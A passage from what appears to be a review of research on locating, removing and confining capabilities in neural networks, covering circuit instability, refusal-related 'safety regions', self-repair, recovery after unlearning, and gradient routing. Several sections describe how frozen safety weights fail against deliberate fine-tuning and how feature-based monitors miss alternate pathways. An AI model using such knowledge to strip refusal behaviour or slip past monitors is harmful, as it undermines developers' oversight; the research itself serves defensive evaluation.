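The researchers also checked that their method could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

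But the circuits in the copying task were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the difference was reversed in four of the five models. Connections specific to one dataset again helped broadly with the others.

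The results show that the search is unstable and that many different small circuits are sufficient, but not whether the model itself contains several independent pathways for the task.

### Circuits that change with the analysis

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices in the analysis, including how to score connections, what to replace ablated activations with, and how to judge the resulting circuit. The study combined options for these choices from published software and used only GPT-2 small and the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections.

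Mahale asked whether two auditors documenting the same system under the EU AI Act would reach the same conclusion. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and how widely it is spread. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. 41% of analyses gave the most common statement, which placed the behaviour in early layers, and 28% gave the next most common, which placed it in late layers.

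If everyone judged circuits with the same metric, the disagreement would fall to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs still differed on the layers. The rate for pairs of random circuits of matching sizes was 38.2%, so the circuits carry some information about location.

Mahale also tested whether these circuits were different versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues had found. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

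### Why the two studies disagree

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word | Completing a name |
| What varied | Words in the prompts | Mostly the method of analysis |
| Circuit accuracy | 88% to 96% in the four larger models | 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size |
| Agreement on individual examples | 78% to 93% in the four larger models | 60% |

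Part of the disagreement comes from the metric. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of examples even if their errors are unrelated, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. At the accuracies in the Pythia study, unrelated errors would give agreement of about 79% to 92%, almost the same as the observed range, so that agreement is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The better evidence is that connections found with one set of words also help with the others.

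Low kappa is only weak evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms. In the GPT-2 study, raw agreement rose to 92% at the circuit size where accuracy was highest, yet kappa stayed below 0.05. Accurate circuits make few errors, and some of these may come from the disruption caused by ablating the rest of the network, so two circuits could share a mechanism and still fail on different examples.

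The circuits accepted in the studies also differed greatly in quality. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the least accurate circuits were right about half the time, the same as guessing between the two names. More than half of the circuits qualified under comprehensiveness, a metric that measures the damage from removing a circuit and so tests necessity but not sufficiency. In the four larger Pythia models, by contrast, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

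The search method matters too. Mahale used methods that rank connections by gradient-based scores. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried such a method on the four larger Pythia models, circuits of the usual size were only 2% to 15% accurate. The circuits needed two to five times as many connections to reach about half of the full model's accuracy.

Metrics, selection rules and search methods therefore explain at least part of the disagreement. Nobody has run both designs on the same model and task, so we don't know how much the differences in model and task contribute. Mahale plans to replicate the name task on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which would remove one of these differences.

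### Many good partitions of one graph

Network scientists have a similar problem when they divide a graph into groups, even without the complications of ablation. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, studied modularity, the score that Lange and colleagues used to cluster neurons. For a graph with m edges, it is

Q = Σ over groups [ e/m − (d/2m)² ],

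where e is the number of edges inside a group and d is the sum of its members' degrees. The squared term is the share of edges expected inside the group by chance.

In a graph of k equally connected groups with few edges between them, merging two groups lowers modularity Q by at most 2/k², which is only 0.005 for 20 groups. If the 20 groups form a chain, a partition can cut or keep each of the 19 links between neighbours, which gives 2¹⁹, or 524,288, partitions. Those that merge many groups score much lower, but a large number score almost as well as the best. The number of good partitions grows with the number of groups, so a graph with a clearly modular structure can have especially many.

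These partitions can differ substantially. Good and colleagues found that high-scoring partitions of a graph of the chemical reactions in the bacterium *Treponema pallidum* differed even in their largest groups. They expect other clustering scores to have the same problem. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) treats this problem as a reason to interpret results cautiously rather than to abandon modularity.

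One remedy is consensus clustering, which counts how often each pair of nodes falls in the same group over many runs and then clusters the counts. But *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) points out that this method assumes a single representative partition exists, and some nodes may not clearly belong to any one group. A polysemantic neuron could easily be such a node.

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) prove in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that a graph's edges cannot determine its true groups, because different processes with different groups can produce the same graph. Their example is a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions. One standard statistical model fits the club's network better when it separates leaders from followers than when it separates the factions. Both are reasonable ways to describe the club,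 though researchers often treat the factions as the right answer when testing algorithms.

They also prove that all clustering methods have the same average accuracy over all possible problems. A method can still be better for a restricted class of graphs if its assumptions suit them, but one that works well on social networks, for example, may not work well on neurons.

The karate club also gives a reason not to judge groups of neurons by how well they match human categories such as mathematics and code, because a poor match could mean either that the algorithm failed or that the network is organised in some other way. Researchers can at least run experiments on a neural network, which gives them more evidence than the edges of a graph. Experiments will rule out some partitions, but in the XOR networks many explanations still fit the results.

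### Criteria that conflict

Adding criteria can reduce the number of acceptable decompositions, but researchers do not agree on the criteria. Sparse autoencoders allow features to share neurons. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, instead make low overlap part of the definition of a decomposable network. Their definition covers classifiers and has three conditions:

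- **Fidelity:** the parts together must usually give the same answer as the original network on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change would alter the answer.
- **Low overlap:** for any two parts, the number of units they share, divided by the number of units in either, must be at most γ.
- **Reduction:** each part must be smaller than the original network by at least a chosen fraction.

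Without the last two conditions, several copies of the whole network would count as a decomposition. But the limit on overlap can also exclude parts that need to share units. If a network has 100 units and two functions each need 60 of them, the parts must share at least 20, giving an overlap of at least 0.2. The same network would fail with γ = 0.1 and could pass with γ = 0.3. The result also depends on the choice of units, because two features can use all the same neurons and still have separate directions.

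Lee and colleagues built one part per class by learning which units to keep. Language classifiers largely met their criteria, but vision models often did not. The researchers suggest that many vision tasks have intrinsic barriers to decomposition. A failed search is only weak evidence for such barriers, because another method might find parts that meet the criteria. Meeting the criteria also doesn't single out one decomposition, because the definition requires only that a suitable one exists, and there may be several.

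### Whether there is one right answer to find

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) questions the search for a single true decomposition and defends *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding a system often takes several models suited to different purposes. A biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule without treating any one of them as the only real level. Similarly, the best decomposition for detecting deception may not be the best for controlling a model's output. On this view, a feature splitting into finer ones in a larger dictionary is not necessarily a failure, because both the coarse and fine descriptions may be useful.

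Other researchers hope to find the network's own parts. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints", and Williams and colleagues quote a 2024 review's phrase "ground truth network features". One argument for this hope is that a trained network has fixed weights and performs a definite computation, so stricter tests might eventually eliminate the wrong accounts of it. The Pythia results offer some support, because the heads that carry out the standard copying mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the text and copies what followed, appeared in the common core far more consistently than the other connections did.

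Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Having several explanations of a network may not be a problem if they only have to predict and control it, but current tests are not strict enough if an explanation has to reveal the actual mechanism. The tests are also not strict enough to show that a capability is located only in one part of the network, because another decomposition that passes them may place some of the capability elsewhere.

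## Testing the claim that a capability lives only in one part

A developer may not need a unique decomposition of a whole network. For many safety purposes, it would be enough to know that one capability, C, lives only in one part, P. That statement combines four claims:

- **Removal:** removing P removes C.
- **Sufficiency:** P can still produce C when the other units under test are off.
- **No recovery:** the model without P cannot do C under other prompts or after light retraining.
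- **No other function:** P does nothing except C.

The no-recovery claim implies the removal claim, but otherwise a part can satisfy one claim and fail another. If every computation passes through one layer, removing that layer removes C along with everything else, so the layer satisfies the removal claim even though it has many other functions. If two parts can each perform C on their own, each satisfies the sufficiency claim but fails the removal claim, because the other can still perform C.

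For a capability C to live only in part P, removing P must eliminate C, and C must not recover afterward. P does not have to produce C on its own, because C may depend on general skills, such as reading the question, that other parts supply. How much else the model loses along with C depends on whether P has other functions.

| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Ablate P and check that C falls to the level of a model that never had it | Other prompts and replacement values |
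| Sufficiency | Ablate the other units and check that C survives | Whether those units could do C without P |
| No recovery | Ablate P, search for prompts that bring C back, and retrain on a fixed budget | Better searches and larger budgets |
| No other function | Ablate P and measure many other abilities | Abilities that nobody measured |

Readers can easily infer more from a decomposition than its tests support. A hard partition gives each neuron one label by design, so the label is not evidence that the neuron has no other function. A sufficiency test can show that a small circuit produces a behaviour, but not that the behaviour happens only there. A clear description of a dictionary entry does not show that deleting the entry would delete the concept. Many small contributions from units below an attribution cut-off can add up to a large share of a behaviour. A list of high-scoring units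 therefore does not show that the other units are irrelevant, or that the behaviour would not recover if the listed units were removed. A double dissociation compares only two functions, so either part may have others.

The claim of no recovery is the hardest to test because it covers every prompt. If 300 randomly chosen prompts all fail to produce C, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate on such prompts is below about 1%, and someone who searches for a working prompt may need only one.

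A retraining test needs a comparison model, because enough retraining can teach a model almost anything. If a model without part P regains capability C from 50 examples, while a similar model that never had C needs 5,000, much of C probably survived the removal of P. If both models need 5,000 examples, the first model probably learned C from scratch during retraining.

### Whether different datasets find the same "safety region"

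Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and several research groups have tried to find the weights responsible for this behaviour, which is C here. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that a "safety region" should meet three requirements. Changing it should change how the model handles harmful requests, the change should leave other abilities alone, and different sets of harmful requests should lead to the same region. The first requirement corresponds to the claim about removal, and the second to the claim of no other function. All four claims depend on the third, because if P changes with the dataset, it is unclear which part the claims are about.

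They examined four methods, each with different units:

- **Individual weights.** Two scores rank the weights in each matrix. SNIP multiplies a weight by the gradient of the loss, and Wanda multiplies its absolute value by the size of its inputs. The region is the top few per cent.
- **Neurons.** SafeNeuron selects rows or columns of weight matrices whose removal strongly changes the model's internal state on every harmful request in the dataset.
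- **LoRA weights.** LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. NLSR makes a model safer in this way and selects the largest entries of simplified versions of those matrices.
- **Layers.** SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive layers in the middle of the model.

For the first three methods, Li and colleagues used ten datasets of harmful requests. One came from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples of the same size from a public collection. They measured overlap as the number of units in all ten safety regions divided by the number in at least one. They then found the region for ordinary instructions with the same method, subtracted it from each safety region, and measured the overlap again. The ranges below cover four models (three for NLSR) and several cut-offs for SNIP and Wanda.

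| Method | Overlap of the ten regions | Overlap after subtracting the ordinary region |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01, 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.001, 0.08 and 0.09 |

These overlaps are far above chance. Two random sets that each contain 1% of the weights would share 0.01% of all weights and together cover 1.99%, giving an overlap of about 0.005. For ten random sets, the expected overlap is about 10⁻¹⁹. SNIP's top 1% regions had an overlap of 0.29 in Llama 2 7B, so the method selects some of the same weights across datasets.

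The recurring units may not be specific to safety. Wanda's score includes the absolute value of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, so large weights tend to rank highly whatever the text is about. This may help explain why Wanda had the highest overlaps. The fall in overlap after subtraction also suggests that many of the recurring units serve ordinary tasks, which counts against the claim that they have no other function.

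Ten-way overlap is a strict measure, however. If ten regions are the same size and their overlap is 0.29, the weights common to all ten could make up anywhere from about 31% to 80% of each region. The share is about 80% if each remaining weight appears in only one region, and about 31% if each appears in nine. The regions may therefore share a substantial core, but a developer who used one dataset would not know which weights belonged to it.

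The choice of datasets can also make a region look more stable than it is. Li and colleagues added SafeNeuron regions for Llama 3 8B one at a time, after subtracting the ordinary region. Overlap fell by only 3.3% when the last dataset added came from the same public collection as most of the others, but by 23.7% when it was the one from the original paper. A researcher who sampled only the public collection might have concluded that the region was stable.

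They also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning gave more similar regions (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). These correlations come from only five datasets, and some were not statistically significant. For SafeNeuron, which they tested on 12 such datasets, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

Li and colleagues could not reproduce SafeLayer's layer-level result, although its first stage did replicate. On all ten datasets, the model's internal states for harmful and ordinary requests began to diverge in similar middle layers. The second stage looks for exact boundaries by scaling the weights in a block of layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a Python process?". Because the original code for counting refusals was not available,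 Li and colleagues tried keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge that agreed closely with a human, but neither reproduced the published results. Across three datasets, the peaks that should have marked the upper boundary in Llama 2 fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29.

The rough location of a capability may be easier to reproduce than its exact location. *Tripwire* (2026) selected 2,500 "safety neurons" in each of three models and found few in the early layers. They were most common in layers 12 to 16 of two Llama models and in layers 15 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B.

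Safety behaviour might occupy a stable set of directions even if the set of important weights varies. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They took the difference between each model's weights before and after safety training and found its main directions. Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along those directions.

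The main directions increased both mathematical accuracy and harmfulness more than random directions that kept an equal share of the change. Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned on a mixture of the two datasets and deleted the main directions from the resulting change. This reduced mathematical accuracy faster than deleting random directions did, but it didn't reduce harmfulness any more. The main directions therefore seem to matter for learning in general. They found no distinct safety subspace in the activations either, although a map trained specifically to separate safety from usefulness, like those of Saha and colleagues, might do better.

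### Locating a fact and changing it

If a fact lives in one part of a model, that part should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and record its internal states.
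2. Run it again with noise added to the subject, "Paris", so that the right answer becomes unlikely.
3. Restore the recorded states in a few adjacent layers and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

They then used ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, success was slightly lower for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

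That comparison left little variation for tracing to explain. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably came from that layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five kinds of change, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

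Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from several others. Tracing may therefore correctly show where the intact model carries a fact without showing where to change it. A successful edit at P is also weak evidence that the fact was in P, since an edit elsewhere might have worked as well.

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the related practice of fine-tuning only the components identified as important for a task. For arithmetic in Mistral-7B, they compared updating 800 weight matrices chosen by a circuit search with updating 800 chosen at random. Both worked better than updating the whole model, but the matrices chosen by the search had no substantial advantage over the random ones.

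One reason may be that the important components change during fine-tuning, especially in the attention layers. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the matrices from a circuit found after an ordinary fine-tuning run, accuracy improved substantially. A location found before fine-tuning may therefore be out of date.

Some researchers argue that locating the matrices to update works better for factual knowledge because MLP components change less. In an experiment on removing biological knowledge, updating the located matrices scored 73.6% for forgetting and 45.7% for retaining other knowledge, only about two percentage points higher than updating random matrices (71.6% and 44.1%). For a simple pattern-copying skill, the differences were below one percentage point.

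### Self-repair after ablation

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of *self-repair*, in which other units make up for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

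Ahmad and colleagues explain the GPT-2 heads by opposition that existed before the ablation, and they apply the same explanation to larger models. Suppose a main neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, a second neuron subtracts 0.4 for every 1 that the main neuron adds, and the rest of the network adds 4. The total is 5 − 2 + 4 = 7. Ablating the main neuron also ends the subtraction, so the total falls to 4, a measured loss of 3 even though the main neuron was adding 5.

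Ahmad and colleagues tested this account on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, reversing the signal in one or two neurons removed 53% to 57% of the total preference for the right verdict. They then varied that signal and measured 81 later units, mostly neurons and other directions that write to the residual stream. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly linearly with the signal, 52 in the opposite direction to the main neurons and 16 in the same direction. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well.

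Units whose input weights more closely matched the main neuron's output direction tended to respond more strongly, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. An evaluator might therefore find likely compensators from the weights before ablating anything. Gong and colleagues proved that scores for single units can miss dormant backups. The weight match is consistent with that proof because it compares two units and requires knowing the main one. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and one answer position, so other kinds of compensation may occur elsewhere.

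A claim that removing P removes C is false if C survives the ablation, whether because a backup starts working, an opposing unit stops, or the remaining members of a group are enough, as in the six-neuron "an" group. An evaluator therefore has to test the model after the ablation rather than infer the result from P's contribution in the intact model.

### Recovery after unlearning

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge but keeps the rest. A model can stop giving an answer while its weights still contain the information. For example, some weights might add 5 to an answer's score while unlearning makes other weights subtract 6. If later fine-tuning on something else weakens the subtraction to 3, the score rises from −1 to 2 and the model gives the answer again.

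Researchers normally don't know which weights hold a piece of information, so they can't check whether unlearning changed the right ones. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing which weights would hold the information. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on invented personal details, such as email addresses. They split the invented people into six groups and let training on each group's details update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then used several unlearning methods to try to remove the details of three groups while keeping those of the other three.

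Precision here is the probability that a randomly chosen storage weight showed stronger signs of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it was also the best at stopping the model from giving the addresses. A simple method given the true location of the storage weights scored 0.915.

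Boglioni and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on the details of other invented people and made 200 attempts to extract the removed information. Many of the email addresses came back with two of the existing methods, fewer with the best existing method, and fewest with the method that was given the location. The last two methods were equally resistant for numerical details such as phone numbers. Even 200 attempts can miss a leak, because a detail that appears on one attempt in 1,000 would go undetected about 82% of the time.

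The experiment is good evidence that targeting the correct location can make removal more durable, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a location. Boglioni and colleagues deliberately scattered each group's information over random weights, and they note that a normally trained model may not store its memories in a few places.

A behaviour can also return at a different location, even if the original one passed careful tests. In *Fixed-Interface State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied small tasks in which a control token specifies which operation GPT-2 should perform. In a task with three operations, copying an internal state at that token from successful runs to unsuccessful ones gave 79.9% accuracy, compared with 33.3% by chance. Replacing the attention keys and values that depended on this state with those from a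 weaker control lowered accuracy to the control's level, 54.1%, and the reverse replacement restored 79.9%. Copying at other positions and layers worked less well.

In a related task with only addition and subtraction, copying the state gave 91.1% accuracy without any retraining. Lu and colleagues then trained new input vectors at other positions in the prompt while leaving the model's weights alone. With enough examples, the new vectors did at least as well:

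| Position of the trained vector | Training examples | Training steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original control token | 16 | 200 | 91.3% |
| Second number | 16 | 200 | 92.3% |
| First number | 8 | 800 | 91.3% |
| Equals sign | 32 | 800 | 93.7% |

With only four examples, the other positions did much worse than the original one. The original position therefore had an advantage, but light training could overcome it. An evaluator who reports no recovery should state how many examples and training steps they allowed, because the same model could pass with four examples and fail with 16.

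The way researchers locate a part may also affect what knowledge can be recovered after unlearning. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests that choosing components by their effect on the output may leave the knowledge extractable in other ways. It instead looks for the MLP layers where facts are retrieved. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, these are the layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying the sport rises quickly.

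### Removing, freezing and monitoring a part

To remove a dangerous capability, the capability must disappear and not recover, and P must have few other functions for the model to remain useful. The last requirement is a matter of degree. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. With all three methods, models with less entangled knowledge lost less of what they were meant to keep for the same amount of forgetting.

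Freezing "safety" weights during fine-tuning relies on a different claim, that refusal behaviour will survive any change to the other weights. An ordinary sufficiency test does not establish this, because it switches the other units off and doesn't retrain them. Suppose a neuron triggers a refusal when its input times its weight exceeds 1. With an input of 0.8 and a weight of 2, the product is 1.6 and the model refuses. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that the input falls to 0.4, the product falls to 0.8 and the model no longer refuses, although the frozen weight is still 2.

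Results differ on how well freezing parts of a network preserves safety. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) identified about 3% of weights as critical to safety in Llama 2 chat models, but found that freezing them protected only against minor changes. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that freezing safety neurons does not generally prevent deliberate fine-tuning attacks. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing neurons or layers preserved safety without harming usefulness. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) also considers freezing effective at maintaining baseline safety, although freezing limits how far the model can adapt to new tasks.

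Differences in fine-tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Training on an ordinary task does not particularly favor changes that work around the frozen weights, while training on harmful answers rewards any change that avoids a refusal. Freezing could therefore reduce accidental damage to refusal behavior but still fail against someone determined to remove it.

A monitor that watches chosen features relies on the claim that the model never does C without activating P. This claim resembles no recovery, except that no part has been removed or frozen, so the model could use another pathway at any time. A dictionary can miss such a pathway by leaving out a low-variance direction. Absorption is another risk, because a monitor that watches only a general entry for "weapons" will miss cases where a more specific entry is active instead.

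False alarms depend on whether P has other functions. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million requests, a monitor that flags every request that activates the feature would flag 90 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a definition of "safety-specific neurons" as neurons that are active on harmful queries and dormant on benign ones. Researchers can check dormancy only on the benign queries they try, so they can't fully rule out other functions. To show that a neuron is active on fewer than one benign query in 10,000, they would need to test about 30,000 benign queries and find no activations.

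### What a partial location can still do

Knowing which part of a network supports a capability is often useful even if other parts support it too. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) explicitly assumes that a sparse set of MLP neurons can effectively influence safety behaviour. This can be true even if other neurons also influence that behaviour and the chosen ones have other functions. Someone who wants a model to refuse more reliably in another language needs only a set of neurons that has that effect when adjusted.

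Li and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, which concern how consistently methods find the same region and don't refute the effects those methods have shown in particular settings. They suggest that a safety region could be a rough area without precise boundaries, or that other neurons could take over if someone froze the region. A rough area would still help researchers decide where to look first. Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing on these grounds, since it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

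Locating only part of a capability can also speed up unlearning and delay the capability's recovery. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) presents an unlearning method that concentrates its changes on a located set of weights. The method takes about one thirty-fourth of the time needed to retrain the whole model, and the capability takes longer to return when someone later fine-tunes on relevant examples. This delay doesn't prevent recovery, but it can be useful if the developer controls who may fine-tune the model and can detect repeated attempts.

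A developer could make such evidence more informative by reporting measured effects instead of a location. For example, a hypothetical report might state that ablating P lowered success on 2,000 specified tasks from 80% to 5% and ordinary performance by two points, and that the model regained half the capability after fine-tuning on 500 examples. These three results each address a different one of the four claims, leaving out only sufficiency, which the developer doesn't need. For sensitive data, Boglioni and colleagues suggest it may be better to confine the information to particular weights during training than to look for it afterwards.

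## Assigning capabilities to separate parts during training

Boglioni and colleagues knew which weights held the invented personal details because they had restricted which weights each group of details could change. Developers could do the same with dangerous capabilities. For example, they could decide before training which weights will learn virology, then delete those weights from the version most people use.

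### Why separate experts are not enough

Many large language models already contain separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has a set of smaller networks, called experts, in place of its single MLP block. As *RouterInterp* (2026) describes, a router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix to get one score per expert, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities gᵢ(x). Only the few experts with the highest probabilities run, and the layer's output is

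y = Σ over the selected experts of gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x).

Training adjusts the router along with the experts, so nobody chooses what each expert learns. Without intervention, models tend to use only a few of their experts, so developers usually add a load-balancing loss that penalizes uneven use.

Using experts equally does not make them specialise. In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained sets of eight experts on mixtures of text-classification tasks and measured how much of each expert's training signal came from its main task. The share was 44% without load balancing, and it stayed at 44% with two load-balancing losses that spread examples much more evenly across the experts. Training the router to group examples with similar gradients raised the share to 56%, so much of the signal still came from other tasks.

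Load balancing can also hinder specialisation. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that early models spread each subject over all the experts because they balanced the load within small batches, whose tokens often come from a single subject. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) likewise says that balancing within batches pushes every expert to learn every domain. Newer models balance over much larger batches or without an added loss, and *Seeing but Not Thinking* reports that both approaches produce significant specialisation by subject.

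This specialisation need not match the categories a developer cares about. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains that the router's scores are a linear function of the token's vector, so tokens with similar vectors must go to similar experts. The paper confirms this in five models. Whether two virology texts use the same experts therefore depends on how the model represents them. In some deeper layers, prompts on unrelated subjects used almost identical experts while the model was processing the prompt, although the other experts still mattered once it began generating text. The paper also cites earlier studies in which a shared set of experts handled most of the traffic in every subject. Deleting the few experts used more for virology than for other subjects would leave that shared set in place.

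### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that uses data labels to control which parts of a network learn from each example. In ordinary training, a forward pass computes the network's prediction, and a backward pass computes a gradient for every weight, which determines how the weight should change. Gradient routing normally leaves the forward pass unchanged and multiplies selected gradients by a mask that depends on the example's label. A mask value of 0 blocks learning, and 1 allows it. If the mask blocks everything except a few designated neurons, only those neurons learn from the example, and the developer can delete them after training.

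A developer could instead leave the labelled data out of training, which is called data filtering. The main argument for gradient routing is that it can also remove some of what the network learns from dangerous data that the labels miss. Suppose a network's output is a + b, both weights start at 0, and the right output on dangerous examples is 1. Labelled examples change only b, and unlabelled ones change a and b equally. If a random half of the dangerous examples have labels, b changes twice as much as a, and training ends with a = 1/3 and b = 2/3. Deleting b then leaves a third of the skill. With filtering, the network has only a, and the unlabelled examples eventually raise it to 1.

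Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. They propose that labelled data create features in the designated region, and that these features also improve predictions on similar unlabelled data. The remaining errors are then smaller, so the other weights have less to learn.

To test this, they trained a small transformer on children's stories and treated those that mention forests or trees as the unwanted data. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted ability than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of the unwanted stories, but it also harmed performance on the other stories. When every label was present, filtering made the ability hardest to restore through retraining. A method called DEMix, which gives each domain its own expert and runs one expert at a time, worked only with complete labels. Its expert for tree stories never ran on the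 unlabelled ones, so it could not learn from them.

In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion also damaged performance on unrelated text. After brief fine-tuning on web text and retraining on two virology texts, the increases were 0.18 on virology texts and 0.03 on web text. The virology increase was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement, so the effect extended beyond those tokens.

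### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the mask applies. Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations, which also disturbs the gradients that pass back through them to earlier layers and still lets unwanted data change some of the shared weights. Selective gradient masking computes every gradient normally and then sets the gradients of the protected weights to zero. It treats three kinds of data differently:

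| Data | Designated weights in the forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | On | Only the designated weights |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |
| Labelled as safe | Set to zero | All except the designated weights |

Training on safe data with the designated weights at zero prepares the rest of the network to work without them.

In one test, a model with 64 million parameters was trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill. The designated weights belonged to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, the model after those weights were deleted was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The researchers call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, about 0.7%, the *leakage*. Filtering has a leakage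 of 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Shilov and colleagues then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text it needed to match a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million |
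| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |

Masking weakened the model about as much as cutting its training compute by 5% to 6%. This may explain part of its resistance to relearning, because a slightly weaker model has more to regain. Shilov and colleagues also tested a model that had only biology filtered out of its data and was trained less, so that its general ability matched the masked model's. The two models' recovery curves converged in the later stages. Masking therefore made the removal about as durable as filtering did, and much more durable than unlearning after training.

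### GRAM step by step

A developer may want to give virologists one version of a model and security researchers another. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) introduced gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that produces all the versions in one run.

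Each MLP block contains a large core MLP, which always runs, and one small auxiliary module for each restricted capability. The block's output is the core's output plus the outputs of whichever modules are on. There is no learned router, because the data's label decides which modules run:

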